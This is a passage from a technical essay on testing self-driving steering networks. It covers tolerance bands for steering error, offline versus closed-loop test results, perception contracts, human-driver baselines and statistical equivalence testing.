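Suppose a network is wrong by 1° on four consecutive images at 25 m/s, which takes 0.2 seconds. The car moves only 8 cm sideways in that time, but it ends up pointing 1.8° away from the direction of the lane. If the wheels then return to the angle that suits the road, nothing straightens the car, so it keeps drifting at 0.78 m/s and covers the remaining 42 cm to the edge of its lane in just over half a second. An offline test that compared the outputs with the angle for the road would record four bad frames followed by about ten perfect ones, during which the car leaves its lane.

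The one-second bands have the same weakness. At the end of the second, the car has used its whole margin and is still moving sideways at 1 m/s, whatever its speed along the road. If the correction is as large as the error, stopping the drift takes another second and another half metre. To keep the total drift within half a metre, the tester has to halve the band, to 0.13° at 25 m/s and 0.8° at 10 m/s.

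### What feedback corrects

In a moving car, the next images show that the car is off centre, and a good system steers back. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, study an electric cart that does this with a standard rule, the Stanley controller:

steering = ψ + arctan(K·d/v)

Here d is the distance back to the lane centre, ψ is the turn needed to line up with the lane, and K sets how strongly the cart reacts to being off centre. The wheels limit how far the cart can steer.

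Add a constant bias b to this steering. The car drifts until the distance term cancels the bias, and then runs parallel to the lane at an offset of v·tan(b)/K. With the cart's K of 0.45, a bias of 0.52° produces an offset of half a metre at 25 m/s, and at 10 m/s it takes 1.3°. The bias can last all day without pushing the car any further. (The cart drives at 2.8 m/s, and a motorway controller would have its own K, so these values only illustrate the effect.)

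Feedback removes most of a steering error because the estimates of d and ψ are correct. But if fog makes the lane appear 30 cm further left than it is, the controller will hold the car 30 cm too far left while the misreading lasts.

These are the bands for half a metre under four different assumptions:

| Assumption | 10 m/s | 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One second, measured at the rear axle, no tyre slip | 1.60° | 0.26° |
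| One second, measured at the front axle, no tyre slip | 1.03° | 0.21° |
| One second, measured at the rear axle, with tyre slip | 1.91° | 0.56° |
| Lasting bias, with feedback | 1.29° | 0.52° |

The first row uses the formula above, which tracks the rear axle. The front axle swings out further as the car turns, so a front corner reaches the line first. The third row uses the tyre slip from the wet-bend example, 3° per g, which makes the car respond less to steering at high speed. It leaves out the short time a real car takes to settle into the turn.

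### Can one bound serve every speed?

No fixed steering tolerance in degrees suits every speed. A steering error of 1.6° moves the car half a metre at 10 m/s but 3.1 metres, almost a whole lane, at 25 m/s. A test with a bound of 0.26°, which suits 25 m/s, would report a fault at 10 m/s for an error that moves the car only 8 cm. The tolerable error shrinks by a factor of at least 2.5 at the higher speed under all the assumptions in the table, though the exact factor varies. DeepRoad uses bounds of 10° to 40°. If these are steering-wheel angles, even the tightest comes to 0.7° at the front wheels, which is wider than every motorway value in the table.

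A fixed limit on sideways acceleration works better than a fixed limit on steering error. A steering error of δ adds v²δ/L to the car's sideways acceleration, where v is the car's speed and L is its wheelbase. At any speed, a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² moves the car half a metre in one second. A tester who knows the car's speed in each frame can convert the acceleration limit into a steering tolerance for that frame.

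This band applies to a single output, but a metamorphic relation compares two, so the band can't serve directly as the relation's ε. On the wet bend, the careful driver changes steering by 0.34° and would fail a test with an ε of 0.26°. Two outputs that are each within 0.26° of the same correct angle can differ by up to 0.51°, so if they differ by more, at least one is outside the band. If ε is set to twice the band and the relation itself is right, every violation involves a steering error that matters under the chosen assumptions.

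### Offline scores against simulated drives

Two studies from one research group measured how well offline errors predict lane departures. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested Autumn and Chauffeur in 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. The scenarios varied the road, weather, traffic and surroundings. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a third Udacity network, Komanda, and 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of values of the simulator's 32 settings.

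For the offline test, the simulator produced a sequence of images, each labelled with the steering angle the road required. A network passed if its average absolute error was below 0.1, or 2.5° on DeepTest's 25-degree scale. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car through the same scenario and passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre.

| Study and network | Passed both | Failed both | Failed only in the closed loop | Failed only offline |
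|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Autumn | 4 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 2019, Chauffeur | 9 | 24 | 17 | 0 |
| 2021, Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| 2021, Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| 2021, Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

In 2021 tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, the networks failed 224 closed-loop runs, and the offline test missed 150 of those failures (67%). In one scenario, the error on every image was below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute such cases to small errors that accumulate over time, as the lane formula predicts. At 30 km/h, a constant steering error of 1° moves a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase about 1.6 metres sideways in 2.7 seconds.

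According to both abstracts, large offline errors always led to severe violations in the closed loop, but the later study has two exceptions among 76 cases. In both, the offline error was just over its limit and the departure just under its own, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the road had ended before the car could drift further. The agreement is less impressive because the networks failed 83% of all closed-loop runs, so if an offline test had failed scenarios at random, about five in six of those scenarios would also have failed in the closed loop.

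They also searched for conditions under which the quick offline test could replace the slower online one. In more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate, they found no rule that predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The most reliable rule predicted disagreement, which occurred about 95% of the time for Autumn on curved roads.

### Where the 2.5° came from

Ul Haq and colleagues calculated that an offline steering-error limit of about 2.5° would match the one-metre departure. They assumed that the car travels at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds without correction, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to brake.

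The 2.5° limit is right for a heading error, since a car pointing 2.5° away from the lane covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds and ends up 0.98 metres to one side. But the networks predict steering angles, and a constant steering error of 2.5° would move the car 3.9 metres sideways in the same time. A steering error of only 0.63°, or 0.025 on the networks' scale, would move it one metre. The offline limit was therefore about four times too wide, even at 30 km/h, the slowest speed considered for normal roads.

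Part of the gap between the two kinds of test comes from the choice of limit. A limit of 0.025 would have caught more of the missed failures, but it would hardly have been usable because all three networks would have failed in good weather. Their average errors on Udacity's ordinary test recording were 0.034 for Autumn, 0.039 for Komanda and 0.055 for Chauffeur. Some of those errors cancel from one frame to the next, but they count the same in an average that ignores direction as errors that all push the car the same way. Ul Haq and colleagues write that a limit of 0.05 would change the counts but not the conclusion, which seems likely given how many closed-loop runs failed.

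The simulator may also account for some of the failures. Chauffeur did worse on simulated images than on matching real ones, by 0.08 on average. The scale of the steering values could be another cause. Ul Haq and colleagues took their interpretation of these values from DeepTest and note that they found the unit stated nowhere else. If an output of 1 means one radian at the steering wheel, it corresponds to about 3.8° at the front wheels. A simulator that applied 25° instead would steer over six times too sharply, which could push a car out of its lane even with a good network.

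Even allowing for all this, the offline score was a poor measure of safety. But the networks date from the 2016 Udacity contest, and newer ones may drift less.

### Perception contracts

The lane formula works back from a harmless movement of the car to a steering error. A perception contract works back one step further, to the error that the perception system can safely make about the car's position. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in a study of driving software in which a neural network estimates where the car is in its lane and an ordinary program steers by that estimate.

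Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the idea to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who knows this can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

The formal version needs a set R of safe states which the car never leaves once it is inside, as long as its perception is perfect. A state x might consist of the car's position and heading. The contract M gives, for each state x, the set of estimates that the network may return. It has to meet two conditions, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call conformance and correctness:

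- **Conformance:** for every state in R and every environment in a stated range, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every state in R and every estimate in M(x), the controller's response keeps the car in R.

Engineers can prove correctness, because it involves only the controller's code and a model of how the car moves, but they can't prove conformance, since nobody can write down exactly which images a camera could record from a given position. Astorga and colleagues propose testing conformance extensively instead, which makes the safety argument a mathematical proof with one premise supported by experiment.

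### A lane-keeping contract in steps

Hsieh and colleagues worked through an example in 2021, before the term existed. Their cart has a wheelbase of 1.75 metres and follows a straight lane 4 metres wide, correcting its steering every 0.1 seconds. LaneNet, a lane-detection network, estimates d and ψ from the camera image, and the Stanley controller uses these estimates to steer.

They first chose the property to preserve. The size of the steering correction that the controller would command with perfect perception, |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, must never grow from one step to the next.

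They then divided the states within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15° of the lane's direction into cells of, for example, 0.3 metres by 3°. For each cell they generated at least 300 simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They used a linear regression on LaneNet's estimates to find its usual bias in that cell. The allowed estimates form a circle around the biased value.

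An optimisation program set the radius by finding the nearest estimate that would make the required correction grow. The program checker CBMC then confirmed that the controller's code preserved the property for every estimate inside the circles.

If the cart is 1.05 metres left of centre and points 13.5° further left, it steers 23.1° to the right with perfect perception. By the cart's equations, any angle above about 2.9° to the right keeps the required correction from growing, so an error of 20° is acceptable. If the cart is only 5 cm left of centre and parallel to the lane, the ideal steering is 0.46° to the right, and any angle from zero to 4.5° to the right is acceptable. An error of just over 0.46° to the left makes the required correction grow, and at the exact centre any error does.

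Astorga and colleagues expect a car to tolerate more steering error in the middle of its lane, where it has the most room, than at the edge. This holds if the car only has to stay within the lane. If its tracking error must never grow, even a tiny mistake in the middle counts as a violation. Testers therefore have to defend their choice of safety property instead of their choice of ε, though a property is easier to argue about than a number of degrees.

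Hsieh and colleagues then measured how often LaneNet's estimates on new images fell inside the circles. With the smallest cells, the share exceeded 90% in several. It was very low near the centre and where the cart was off to one side but already heading back. They argue that the failure at the centre matters little because the cart is where it should be. That is reasonable for a cart at walking or jogging pace, but a complete proof still has to show that the cart can't drift from the centre to the edge.

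The circles also combine distance in metres and angle in radians into a single radius, so an error of 10 cm counts the same as one of 5.7°, although the two can affect the steering very differently.

### From fixed limits to limits that vary

Astorga and colleagues replaced the circles with logical formulas. A learning program generates a formula that covers all the network's estimates on a set of images. A checker either accepts the formula or returns a state and an estimate that would break the safety property, in which case the program generates another formula. They point out that such a contract can reveal a fault even when the car drives well. An incorrect estimate that did no harm on a dry road at low speed may still violate a contract that covers wet roads and higher speeds.

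Researchers have since applied contracts to aircraft, whose motion is more complicated. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers a plane landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, and identifies a low sun as a condition that could make vision-based control unsafe. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a procedure for excluding such conditions. They start with a wide range of lighting conditions and fit a contract to the network's errors. If they can't show that the aircraft converges on its approach path, they shrink the range and try again. The result is an operational design domain derived from a safety requirement, in this case an error below 3.6 metres. However, the convergence proof requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, and the sampling supports this only for a chosen share of images.

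The size of the errors can also depend on the car's state. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng and Waite (2025) use a sample of past errors to calculate separate statistical error limits for different states, so that the worst error found anywhere isn't applied to every situation. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), explains that dividing the states into more regions makes each limit tighter but weakens the overall guarantee, because every region adds its own chance of being wrong. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the fixed accuracy limit with a model of how likely different errors are.

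Miao and colleagues use a contract while the car is driving. Their system takes the network's estimate, works out which true states could have produced it, and has the controller act on the riskiest of them. They tested it in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system had become unsafe. It kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to the contracts, which were based on experiments and did not fully cover the network's errors.

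### Speed, road and controller

A contract holds only for the speed used to calculate it. The range of acceptable steering shrinks from 4.5° to 0.11° when the cart's controller drives a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase at 25 m/s, again 5 cm off centre and parallel to the lane. A test that used the tolerance from the published example would be about 40 times too lenient on a motorway.

The steering error a car can absorb also depends on the road. In a lane 3 metres wide, the car described at the start of this section would have 0.25 metres to spare, which halves every band in the first table. Hsieh and colleagues tested only straight roads. On a bend, the tyres already supply sideways force, and on a slippery surface they may have too little grip left for a correction.

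The assumption about the controller is the hardest to transfer. With a different K, the same misreading of the lane produces a different steering angle, so engineers have to repeat the correctness proof after changing the controller. A network that maps images directly to steering has no separate controller to analyse. A tester can still calculate which steering angles are acceptable in a given state, as in the cart example, but can't prove that the network will steer back in the next state. The tester has to assume how long the error lasts or measure it in a closed-loop test.

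## Can human performance set the tolerance?

Human performance can set parts of a metamorphic test, but it rarely determines the tolerance alone. Perception experiments give a range for the transformation by measuring how much noise or frost an image can take before people stop recognising what is in it. Recordings of several drivers on one road show how much competent steering varies, which gives a tolerance band in degrees. Human ratings of a finished drive suit closed-loop tests and depend more on the car's position in its lane than on its steering angle.

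### Noise that people can't see

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed that a vision network should cope with any image change that doesn't affect human perception. The tester first uses research on human vision to label each output invariant or equivariant, then defines the change mathematically, for example as Gaussian noise, which adds random brightness errors that follow a bell curve. A search then increases the noise until an image-quality measure, used in place of a human viewer, indicates that the difference is visible.

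By this measure, noise on one street photograph counted as invisible up to a variance of 0.067, but YOLO v4, an object detector, changed its output at 0.001. It labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original. Finding the car is an improvement, but it still breaks the relation, which requires the list of detected objects to stay the same.

The value of 0.067 is hard to believe. Hu and colleagues don't give the brightness scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means a typical error of 0.26 per pixel, about a quarter of the way from black to white, which anybody would notice. If it runs from 0 to 255, the noise that disrupted YOLO was about 0.03 of a grey level, and rounding to whole levels would have removed it. YOLO may well be fragile, but one image and one formula are weak evidence about what people can see.

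### Testing people directly

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced the formula's verdict with an experiment on about 2,000 people. They still used image-quality formulas, but only to measure how much an image had changed:

Δ = 1 − VIF

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original image's information survives the change. Δ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and approaches 1 as the content disappears. Limiting Δ works better than limiting the brightness setting, because the same setting can make a dark photograph clearer and wash out a bright one.

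They then defined two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** A(Δ ≤ t_c) ≥ A₀. The network's accuracy on changed images, up to the limit t_c, must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** S(Δ ≤ t_p) ≥ S₀. The share of answers that stay the same, up to the limit t_p, must be at least the share that stay the same when the images have barely changed.

Prediction-preservation is an invariance relation applied to averages, and it needs no correct labels. Correctness-preservation does need them.

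To find the limits, the researchers showed people an image for 200 milliseconds and asked whether it contained a car. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers across eight kinds of change. Each limit is the level of visual change at which people's performance first dropped by a statistically significant amount:

| Change | Accuracy limit t_c | Same-answer limit t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
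| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A small experiment is less likely to detect a drop, so it tends to produce a wider range. The limits also depend on the images. The accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with a set of much lower-resolution images, so a maker who changes the camera should repeat the experiment.

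None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network could fail without losing much accuracy. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, was right on 99.5% of the clean images and 99.1% of the noisy ones. To pass, it had to show with 95% confidence that noise caused no drop. Given the sampling error in that test, its accuracy would have had to be about one percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which would put it above 100%. Other drops were real, such as that of a network called RLAT, which fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

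So the experiment with people set the transformation range but left the tolerance at zero. A tester still has to decide how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable. For steering, the tester would also need to ask people a different question, such as which way the road bends.

### From recognising cars to choosing an action

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, dropped the cut-off and compared people with networks at every level of visual change. They had 7,718 people sort images into 16 categories under 14 kinds of damage. Their main score is

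1 − (area by which human accuracy exceeds the network's) / (area under the human accuracy curve)

A score of 1 means that the network is at least as accurate as people at every level. The tolerance therefore grows with the damage, since the network may get worse as the image does, but no faster than people do. Under frost, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.52, which rose to 0.69 after training on frosted images. None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the whole range. These networks are now old, but testers can reuse the human results with newer networks.

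The experiment also supports the objection that people and machines fail on different inputs. People coped about equally well with several types of noise, while networks reacted differently to Gaussian and uniform noise when it was severe. A tester can therefore reuse one human limit for similar kinds of noise but has to test the network on each. At the highest levels of Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people. A tester who stops at the human limit would not find out whether a car can use that advantage.

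*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), a tool paper, comes closer to what a steering test needs. Three assessors independently watched each change grow stronger until they could no longer confidently tell from the image what a driver should do. The maximum strength is just below that point, and the tool divides the range into five equal steps.

Judging the right driving action is a more relevant task than spotting a car, but three people is a very small sample, and the paper doesn't report how much their judgements differed. The moving rain and snow effects didn't go through this check. Their opacity ranges from 20% to 100%, regardless of how much of the scene remains visible behind them.

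Cameras also have problems that drivers never face. *PerturbationDrive*, for example, can simulate droplets sliding down the lens, while a driver looks through a windscreen with wipers. The assessors therefore have to judge the camera's image, not the view from the driver's seat. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) acknowledges that simulation can't fully reproduce the hardware noise and physical wear of real sensors, so even the simulated camera images lack some faults.

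### How much do good drivers differ?

A transformation range doesn't limit how far the steering may move within it. One possible limit is how much human steering varies when nothing is wrong.

For *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 people drive an instrumented car, mainly on German rural roads. They found that drivers differed widely in how they steered through bends. They also note that current lane-keeping systems mostly keep strictly to the centre of the lane, which is uncommon among human drivers. A simulator study they cite found that many drivers cut bends.

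Cutting a bend changes the steering angle considerably. Suppose the 200-metre bend from the earlier examples turns the road through 30°, and two drivers take it without leaving the lane. One stays in the middle. The other starts half a metre towards the outside, passes half a metre inside the middle at the halfway point, and drifts out again. Her path has a radius of about 229 metres, so at 25 m/s she needs a road-wheel angle of 1.54° halfway round, compared with his 1.76°. She also starts turning almost 8 metres earlier. For about 0.3 seconds she is steering and he isn't, so their angles differ by about 1.5°.

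A tester therefore has to compare drivers at the same point on the road and at similar speeds, because slowing down for rain would by itself change the angle on this bend by 0.34°. The published recordings label stretches where there is oncoming traffic or the driver is following another vehicle, so the tester can leave those out.

### From 62 drivers to a tolerance band

The tester can turn such recordings into a band by sorting every driver's angle at one point and removing an equal share from each end. With 62 drivers, keeping roughly the middle 90% means removing the three smallest angles and the three largest. If the other 56 ran from 1.43° to 2.09° around an average of 1.76° (these numbers are invented), the band would be ±0.33°, and its width would depend on how a few people drove that day.

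This band describes how far one driver is from the average, but a fog test compares a network with itself. The closest human equivalent is the difference between two passes of the same point by the same driver. To estimate that difference, the tester has to separate lasting differences between drivers from the variation within each driver.

Both kinds of variation can be large. *Evaluation of Lane Departure Correction Systems Using a Stochastic Driver Model* (2017), which uses recordings of everyday driving, notes that lane departures differ between drivers and also vary for one driver with the time and place. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, stable differences between drivers account for 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures. Those measures concern following other vehicles, and steering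 may divide differently. But if 56% of the variance in our example comes from differences between drivers, and the angles follow a bell curve, the bands are:

| Comparison | 90% of differences are within |
|---|---|
| One driver and the average of all drivers | ±0.33° |
| Two different drivers | ±0.47° |
| The same driver on two passes | ±0.31° |

For a fog test, ±0.31° is the most defensible of these tolerances, because ±0.47° would accept a network whose driving differed between sunshine and fog as much as one person's driving differs from another's.

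Even a tolerance of ±0.31° is too wide if the error persists. By the simple lane-margin formula, a constant steering error of 0.31° at 25 m/s moves a car about 0.6 metres sideways in one second, more than the half-metre margin used earlier. Human deviations are usually harmless because drivers notice and correct them. An offline test can't show whether the network would do the same, so the tester should also check the average deviation over a second or two against the lane margin.

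Human spread also includes bad driving. Cutting a percentage from each end removes the rarest angles, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous. If a fifth of drivers cut a blind bend too sharply and have the smallest angles in the sample, removing 5% from that end leaves three quarters of them in. Haselberger and colleagues recruited 62 drivers, 45 of them men, from the general population rather than from a panel of experts. A tester should remove unsafe runs, such as those that cross a lane line, before calculating the band. That requires a separate definition of safe driving, which human spread was supposed to make unnecessary.

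### Noise in the recorded angle

The same variation limits any test that compares a network's output with a recorded human angle, as DeepTest does. In the example, a network that always output the average angle of all 62 drivers would steer as well as a tester could require. But it would differ from a randomly chosen driver's recording by more than 0.33° about one time in ten. If the tester tightened the band to 0.2°, it would fail on 32% of recordings.

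The human driver's variation also inflates the error that a tester measures. If it is unrelated to the network's own error, then

measured error² = network error² + human variation²

where each term is a typical (root-mean-square) size. The version of DAVE-2 mentioned earlier had a typical error of 5.6° at the steering wheel. If human steering typically varied by 3° there, the network's own error was about 4.7°. To find out how much a driver really varies, somebody has to drive the same road several times under the same conditions. A data set with one pass over each road doesn't contain that information.

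A metamorphic relation that compares two outputs of the network avoids this problem because it doesn't use the recorded angle. Its tolerance band can therefore be tighter than one that compares the network with a human. The network learned from noisy angles, but training on many similar images averages out much of the noise.

### What people notice when they rate a drive

Another approach is to have people rate recorded drives. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, collected 126 measures of driving quality from research on human drivers and kept the 26 that suited the Udacity driving simulator. They ran DAVE-2 and deliberately damaged copies of it on three tracks, and 63 people rated short videos of the drives from 1 to 5. The raters agreed only fairly well, and Jahangirova and colleagues discarded two of the 12 questionnaires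 because agreement was too low.

Over all tracks, the ratings correlated most strongly with the average distance from the lane centre (−0.64). The correlation was −0.23 for the variability of the steering angle and −0.03 for the average steering angle. For the average steering angle, the correlation changed sign between tracks, from −0.55 on a gentle one to +0.47 on one with narrow curves. People seem to judge where the car goes, and the same steering can look good on one road and bad on another, which is a reason not to ask them for a steering tolerance in degrees.

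Jahangirova and colleagues then turned the measures into test oracles. An oracle accepts a stretch of driving if every measure stays within its threshold:

m₁ ≤ t₁ and m₂ ≤ t₂ and … and mₙ ≤ tₙ

(For measures that fall as driving gets worse, the inequality points the other way.) They set the thresholds so that the undamaged DAVE-2 raised few or no alarms and as many damaged copies as possible did. They then applied the thresholds to Chauffeur and 33 damaged copies of it, none of which crashed or crossed a line. A copy counted as caught if it raised an alarm on at least one stretch. These are some of the results:

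| Measures in the oracle | Damaged copies caught | Stretches with an alarm for the undamaged Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 28 |
| 2 | 16 of 33 | 0 of 28 |
| 2 | 33 of 33 | 2 of 28 |
| 7 | 24 of 33 | 0 of 28 |
| 7 | 33 of 33 | 3 of 28 |

The perfect scores are misleading. A damaged copy counted as caught if it raised at least one alarm, and the undamaged Chauffeur raised at least two at every setting that caught all 33 copies. The best result that separates undamaged from damaged models is therefore 24 out of 33. That is still useful, since a test that checked only for crashes and line crossings would have caught none of them. But these settings were the best of 28 combinations on the Chauffeur results themselves, so a tester who had to choose in advance might do worse.

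The ratings also had little influence on the oracles. Jahangirova and colleagues used them to remove one measure, maximum speed, which didn't correlate with the ratings on any track. They then ranked the remaining measures by how much of the variation between videos each explained. Average distance from the lane centre, the measure that best matched the ratings, came 22nd out of 23, so none of the reported oracles includes it. None includes a steering measure either. Every threshold was based on how DAVE-2 drove, not on the point at which people stopped approving.

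### Letting the ratings choose the limit

A tester could use the ratings more directly by plotting them against the car's largest distance from the lane centre and finding where the average drops below the middle of the scale. *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (2018) gives a rough idea of where that might be. Drivers gave a steering assistant average satisfaction scores of 47.5, 50.6 and 37.3 at lane-deviation settings of 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8 metres. The first two scores did not differ significantly in statistical terms. So drivers minded 0.8 metres but not 0.4, although they were rating the assistant as a whole, not the safety of the drive.

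*DriveJudge* (2026) fits thresholds to human judgement. It tries many combinations of thresholds for measures such as lane keeping and comfort, and keeps the one that best reproduces people's labels of reasonable driving. The best combination matches those labels in 93.8% of cases. However, the procedure switches off a measure that would give a low score to a clip people called reasonable, so some of the agreement comes from using the labels in the scoring. A fair check would use new clips and score them without using their labels.

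Ratings also depend on the setting. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) had 50 people judge simulated drives, partly in virtual reality. People gave lower safety ratings when the car left its lane, as a lane-departure test would. But they judged a departure much more harshly when there were obstacles on the road, and they felt safer when they could control the car's speed. A limit based on ratings from an empty road may therefore be too generous for a busy one. Checking only lane position can also miss danger entirely. In one example from the study, a car ran a red light while keeping perfectly to its lane.

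### A safe car that drives unlike a person

A car that stays exactly in the middle of its lane could fall outside the human range on a bend that most people cut. Unusually steady driving could also fall outside that range on a straight road. In *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System* (2020), cars with steering guidance varied significantly less in lane position than cars under manual control. The guided cars would fail a test that required human-like variation.

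Ratings may have a similar bias. Haselberger and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to prefer a driving style like their own, so raters may mark down a safe car for taking a bend differently than they would.

In a metamorphic test, the tester can avoid much of this by using human data only to limit how much the network's two outputs may differ. A car that follows the lane centre in both sunshine and fog would then pass, even if few people drive that way. The tester still needs a separate check that the car's usual path is safe.

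## When is a deviation a real violation rather than noise?

A deviation is a real violation if chance doesn't explain it and it is large enough to matter for driving. Statistical tests handle chance well if the tester has enough independent evidence, but a video recording provides far fewer independent observations than it has frames. A tester can also use statistics to compare a deviation with a margin, but statistics can't determine what that margin should be.

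### Comparing samples

Some programs can give different outputs for the same input. A route planner that searches at random might find a route of 102 km on one run and 104 km on the next, so a mismatch between one source output and one follow-up output doesn't prove a violation. In 2007, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing for such programs. As Yoo outlines in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, the tester runs the program many times on the source input and equally often on the follow-up input, then uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the two samples of outputs fit the relation. If the relation requires equal outputs, the sample means should differ only by chance.

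An earlier statistical oracle by Mayer needed an explicit formula for the mean, variance or distribution of the correct output. The metamorphic version uses the source runs for comparison, so it needs no such formula.

Comparing means alone misses many faults. In a companion paper, *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) generated 1,280 altered copies of a routine that turns uniform random numbers into normally distributed ones. With samples of 1,000, a test of the mean caught 111 of the copies and a test of the variance caught 150. The two tests together caught 194, and comparing each output with the original routine's caught 208. Steering tests that compare only means have the same weakness. If fog pushes the steering 3° left on half the images and 3° right on the other half, the mean doesn't change but the variance increases.

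### What varies in a steering test

A trained steering network normally gives the same output for the same image, so repeating an offline test on the same images adds no information. Variation in the results comes from the choice of images, which the tester treats as a sample of the roads the car might drive on.

For such a network, the tester should compare each foggy image with its own sunny original. Suppose the steering-wheel angles in a recording have a standard deviation of 10°. The averages for 1,000 sunny images and 1,000 unrelated foggy images would then typically differ by about 0.45° by chance, which would hide a real shift of 0.2°. Comparing the two distributions can also miss a serious failure, because a network that produced the same set of angles in fog as in sunshine, but assigned them to the wrong images, would have the same distribution in both.

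Training is another source of variation. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, point out that a network starts from random weights, so two copies trained on the same data give slightly different outputs. They trained several copies of two networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays, compared the copies' results on source and follow-up data, and found 85.71% of the faults they had planted in the code. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes in a training program, but a car drives with one set of weights, so a violation by that copy still counts even if the average over ten copies is good.

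The original method best suits closed-loop tests in which the simulator's traffic or timing varies from run to run. Suppose the car's largest offset from the lane centre typically varies by 10 cm between runs. About 63 runs in sunshine and 63 in fog would give the tester an 80% chance of detecting a 5 cm increase. Guderlei and colleagues demand much more certainty, so they repeat the whole test 501 times and take a majority vote, which needs at least about 250,000 runs for a stable result. That would take 14 years at half an hour per run, which is roughly what Ul Haq and colleagues needed for each driving scenario.

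### Any shift, or a shift that matters?

Suppose a tester adds fog to 1,000 images and treats the pairs as independent. The steering-wheel angle shifts by 0.2° to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5°. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in that average, is

1.5/√1000 = 0.047°

An ordinary difference test assumes that fog causes no shift. The observed shift of 0.2 is about 4.2 times its standard error of 0.047, and a shift this large would happen by chance about once in 40,000 tests. The tester therefore rejects "no change" and reports a violation.

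An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the shift is at least as large as a stated margin in either direction. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the shift and rejects the assumption only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from 0.12° to 0.28°, well within a margin of 0.5°. So fog changes the steering, but by less than the tester cares about.

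The two tests also disagree when there is little data:

| Image pairs | Mean shift | Difference test | Equivalence test, margin 0.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2° | change found | shift is within the margin |
| 1,000 | 0.6° | change found | not shown to be within the margin |
| 20 | 0.6° | no change found | not shown to be within the margin |

With only 20 pairs, the difference test does not flag a shift of 0.6°, so a developer could get a passing result by testing less. An equivalence test is more appropriate for a car because too little data makes the network less likely to pass.

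Guderlei and colleagues describe earlier tests of image-processing software that also started by assuming the program was faulty. They object that those tests didn't control how often a correct program failed. The tester can control this by choosing the sample size. With a standard deviation of 1.5° and a margin of 0.5°, about 100 independent pairs give a network with no real shift a 90% chance of passing.

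Their own method has a calculated accuracy, δ, which is the smallest average error the test can reliably detect. With their settings and the steering numbers above, δ would be about 0.07°. It shrinks as the sample grows, regardless of how much error the car can tolerate, so it can't serve as a safety margin.

### Rare large errors

The equivalence test in the example checks only the average shift. If the individual shifts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2° and a standard deviation of 1.5°, about one frame in 1,000 still shifts by more than 5°. At 20 frames a second, that is roughly one a minute. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, a 5° shift at the steering wheel turns the front wheels by 0.33°, which is more than the earlier lane example allows for a full second at 25 m/s. One such frame does little harm, but twenty in a row could take the car out of its lane.

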